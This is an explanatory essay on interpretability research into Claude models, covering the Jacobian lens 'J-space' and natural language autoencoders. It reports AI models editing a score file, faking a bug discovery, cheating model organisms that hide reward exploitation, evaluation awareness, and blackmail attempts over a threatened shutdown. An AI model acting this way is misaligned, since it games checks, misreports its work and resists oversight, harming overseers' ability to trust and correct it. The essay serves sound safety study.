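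The best evidence that models reason with the J-space comes from questions with an unstated middle step. For example, answering "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" requires first identifying the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 such questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

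A single swap can also change several kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in none of the 48 trials about small numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that the lens can't read.

### What survives without the J-space

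The researchers then removed the ten most active word vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. But when they did this over a wide range of layers, its score on questions like the one about the spider fell to almost zero. It also became worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets than an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its score on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, which fits the argument that a model can use text for steps it would otherwise have to hold internally.

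Two further experiments distinguish what a model can report from what it can only use. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

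The second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To break its lines in the right place, the model has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the lens as it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. When they swapped the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the model answered 65 but still broke its lines in the same places.

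Suppressing the J-space also made models' accounts of their own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical. It had the same effect on their descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about experience in general, so this result gives no particular reason to think that the vivid accounts accurately reported the models' own states.

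### "Fake" inside but not in the answer

During safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In another case, after failing to find a bug, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as it changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text had mentioned any deception.

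These readings fit what the model did next, so they are fairly easy to believe. The researchers also tested a model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. At the start of this model's replies to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared for a model without this training. The researchers interpret these words as a sign of deceptive intent.

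I would be more cautious here, if only because of when the words first appeared.

The words already appeared after the first stage of training, when the model had read documents describing ways to cheat but nobody had yet rewarded it for cheating. Later training made them stronger. They may partly reflect a learned association between coding requests and cheating, rather than a plan to cheat on the current request. They would still be a useful reason to examine the model more closely.

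A second model organism had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in those of an ordinary model.

The lens can also show a disagreement that has no effect on the answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the activations, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

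### Changing what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with things it could say, then changing what it would say in a situation might change what it does there, even if nobody asks. The researchers tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. Let the model start a task, and stop it partway through.
2. Add a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
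3. Give a copy of the model some principles from Anthropic's constitution and have it write a thoughtful answer that applies them to the task.
4. Train the original model to give that answer without seeing the principles. Only the answer counts in training, so the model gets no practice in doing the task differently.

In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model. In one test, it had to give a progress report partway through a task in which an assistant had planted a bug and passed it off as real. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

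Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed 176 of these word vectors, the score on the first test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. The result was less clear in the role-plays, where removing such vectors also made the untrained model more deceptive.

This is good evidence that the new behaviour depended on representations that the model could put into words. Training on other honest text might have had a similar effect, so the interruptions may not have been essential. If the result holds more widely, teaching an assistant to answer "Have you checked the file?" honestly might also make it more likely to check the file.

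### A description that another model can use

A list of single words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the model under study to write fuller descriptions. The first copy receives an activation vector (all the activations at one token in one layer) and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.

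The error is the squared distance between the original vector *h* and the rebuilt vector *ĥ*, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the second copy to reduce this error and rewards the first for descriptions that lead to a small error. This doesn't require explanations of what the activations mean, but both copies are first trained on some summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the descriptions can turn into gibberish.

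To measure success, the researchers divide the average error by the error from always guessing the average vector, then subtract the result from 1. Guessing the average therefore scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so by this measure the descriptions carry most of the information in the vectors but leave out a substantial part.

The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit", and a description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The second copy turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them.

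This worked about half the time, producing a new line that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description evidently captured something that affected the rhyme. But replacing the model's activations outright with the edited version didn't change the rhyme, so the reconstruction was probably missing something the model needed.

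### Suspecting a test without saying so

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if the description of any one token indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

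The difference between tests and real use is more informative than the percentages themselves. If just 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test, independently of one another, checking 50 tokens per reply would classify 26% of replies as aware, and checking more would raise that figure. The method can also miss awareness. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. A reply counted as aware may also show only that the model recognised a well-known benchmark, not that it suspected a trap.

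An experiment with the Jacobian lens suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed the words "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". Normally, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed 28 word vectors linked to tests and fakery, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

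Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls this concerning, because the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. That seems right, but the removed words included "fake" and "sham", so removing them may have affected the model's representation of falsehood as well as its recognition of the test. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

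### When the translation is wrong

The descriptions of activations sometimes include details that aren't in the text the model read. For the carrot rhyme, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", and for a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source. Anyone can catch these mistakes by reading the text, but a false statement about what the model suspected or intended is much harder to catch.

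The rebuilding error doesn't reliably identify false claims. A false claim that a passage names a certain Korean king may still help the second copy, because it conveys that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference wasn't reliable enough to test individual claims. False claims were also about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

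The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so it may add details that usually accompany a situation but aren't represented in the vector. If a vector represents an affair and a threatened shutdown, the copy could infer that the emails belong to a safety test even if the original model hadn't. Unlike a patient, a vector isn't open to suggestion, but other sources of error remain.

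The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which words didn't have their usual meanings. This probably didn't happen much, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

The Jacobian lens is a fixed calculation that produces a list of words, so it can't invent a sentence, but the reader has to supply the connections between the words. "Leverage", "threatening" and "murder" could describe what the model intends to do, what it fears or what sort of story it thinks it is reading.

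### Which readings hold up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. Among claims about the text, recurring ones were more often true. Recurrence is weaker evidence for claims about the model's thoughts, because a bias in the copy that writes the descriptions would recur too. It is better to test the implications of a reading, as the researchers did with these cases from Opus 4.6.

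| Reading | Check | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a user writing in English for a native Russian speaker, and answered in Russian | Predict what kind of training data would cause this, and look for it | Yes, researchers found prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language |
| The model gave 42 to a user who wanted an odd number because it knew that even numbers earned a reward | Change "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steer with the difference | Yes, it gave odd numbers more often, though the original behaviour was hard to reproduce |
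| The model planned to deceive a user when it reported 491 and didn't mention that its calculator had returned 492 | See when the descriptions mention deception, and trace the answer through the activations | No, they mention it only as the model writes 491, the correct answer, which it had worked out earlier |

The Russian case is particularly convincing because the reading led to a discovery outside the model.

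To study evaluation awareness, researchers compared the lens with the written descriptions on the same activations. They scored each position by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation". They then paired positions where the descriptions indicated awareness with positions where they didn't, and the first kind scored higher in 85% of pairs. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised both measures, and rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary requests generally lowered both. These results support the claim that some tests arouse more suspicion than others. They don't establish how often the model believed it was in a test, and the two methods could share a mistake because they read the same activations.

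Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent without access to the training data investigate the model organism that exploits reward models. The agent discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them. So the method can reveal a planted goal, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, since the agent usually missed this one even with the descriptions. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the supposed biases but not reward models themselves.

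### What outsiders made of it

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the J-space. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. Those findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's software.

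In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with their theory of the human brain, which says that a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a "global workspace", where many specialised processes can use it. They call the discovery a landmark and think the J-space makes information available in a similar way. They are leading experts on the subject, but they have a stake in the findings, which support their own theory.

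They also point out that a language model, unlike the human brain, has no activity that sustains itself without input. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four in human working memory. Further tests suggested that many of these were related words for the same idea, and that the model kept track of only about six unrelated words from a list.

One experiment inspired by their suggestions is relevant to the idea of a censor. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the sentence alluded to or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to avoid naming France. The model apparently had to represent the word first in order to keep it out of its answer.

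A more practical limit is that the lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Anthropic's researchers have built an extension covering about 12,700 common words, which does find "blackmail", but it sometimes shows the answer and misses the steps in between. Neither version shows how the words are related. If a list contains "file" and "secret", the assistant may be hiding something about the file, or the file may contain a password.

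### Asking about what the model can report

If the division between the J-space and the rest of the model's processing holds up, a model's answers are likely to be more accurate about the concepts it is working with than about how it carries out a practised skill. Claude can probably report which sport it has in mind, but its false account of how it added 36 and 59 may be an example of the difficulty with practised skills. Dehaene and Naccache suggest this comparison, though they note the evidence is still thin.

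Asking the model a question also changes what it represents. The length of a line entered the J-space only when someone asked about it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had the information in reportable form beforehand. Ericsson and Simon had a similar worry about asking people to explain their thinking during a task. If a programmer asks why a setting is safe, the assistant may work out a reason that played no part in its decision. Activations recorded before the question aren't affected by it.

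A model's report can depend on its internal state and still be wrong about what drives its behaviour. After the swap, the model called the passage French because its J-space represented French, but something else kept it writing in Spanish.

Suppose the assistant called the setting safe because the programmer seemed to want that answer. If it had considered his wishes as a step in its reasoning, the lens might show a word such as "agree" before the reply, and the assistant might be able to admit its motive. But if training has made agreeing automatic, the motive may never enter the J-space, in which case neither questioning the assistant nor using the lens would reveal it.
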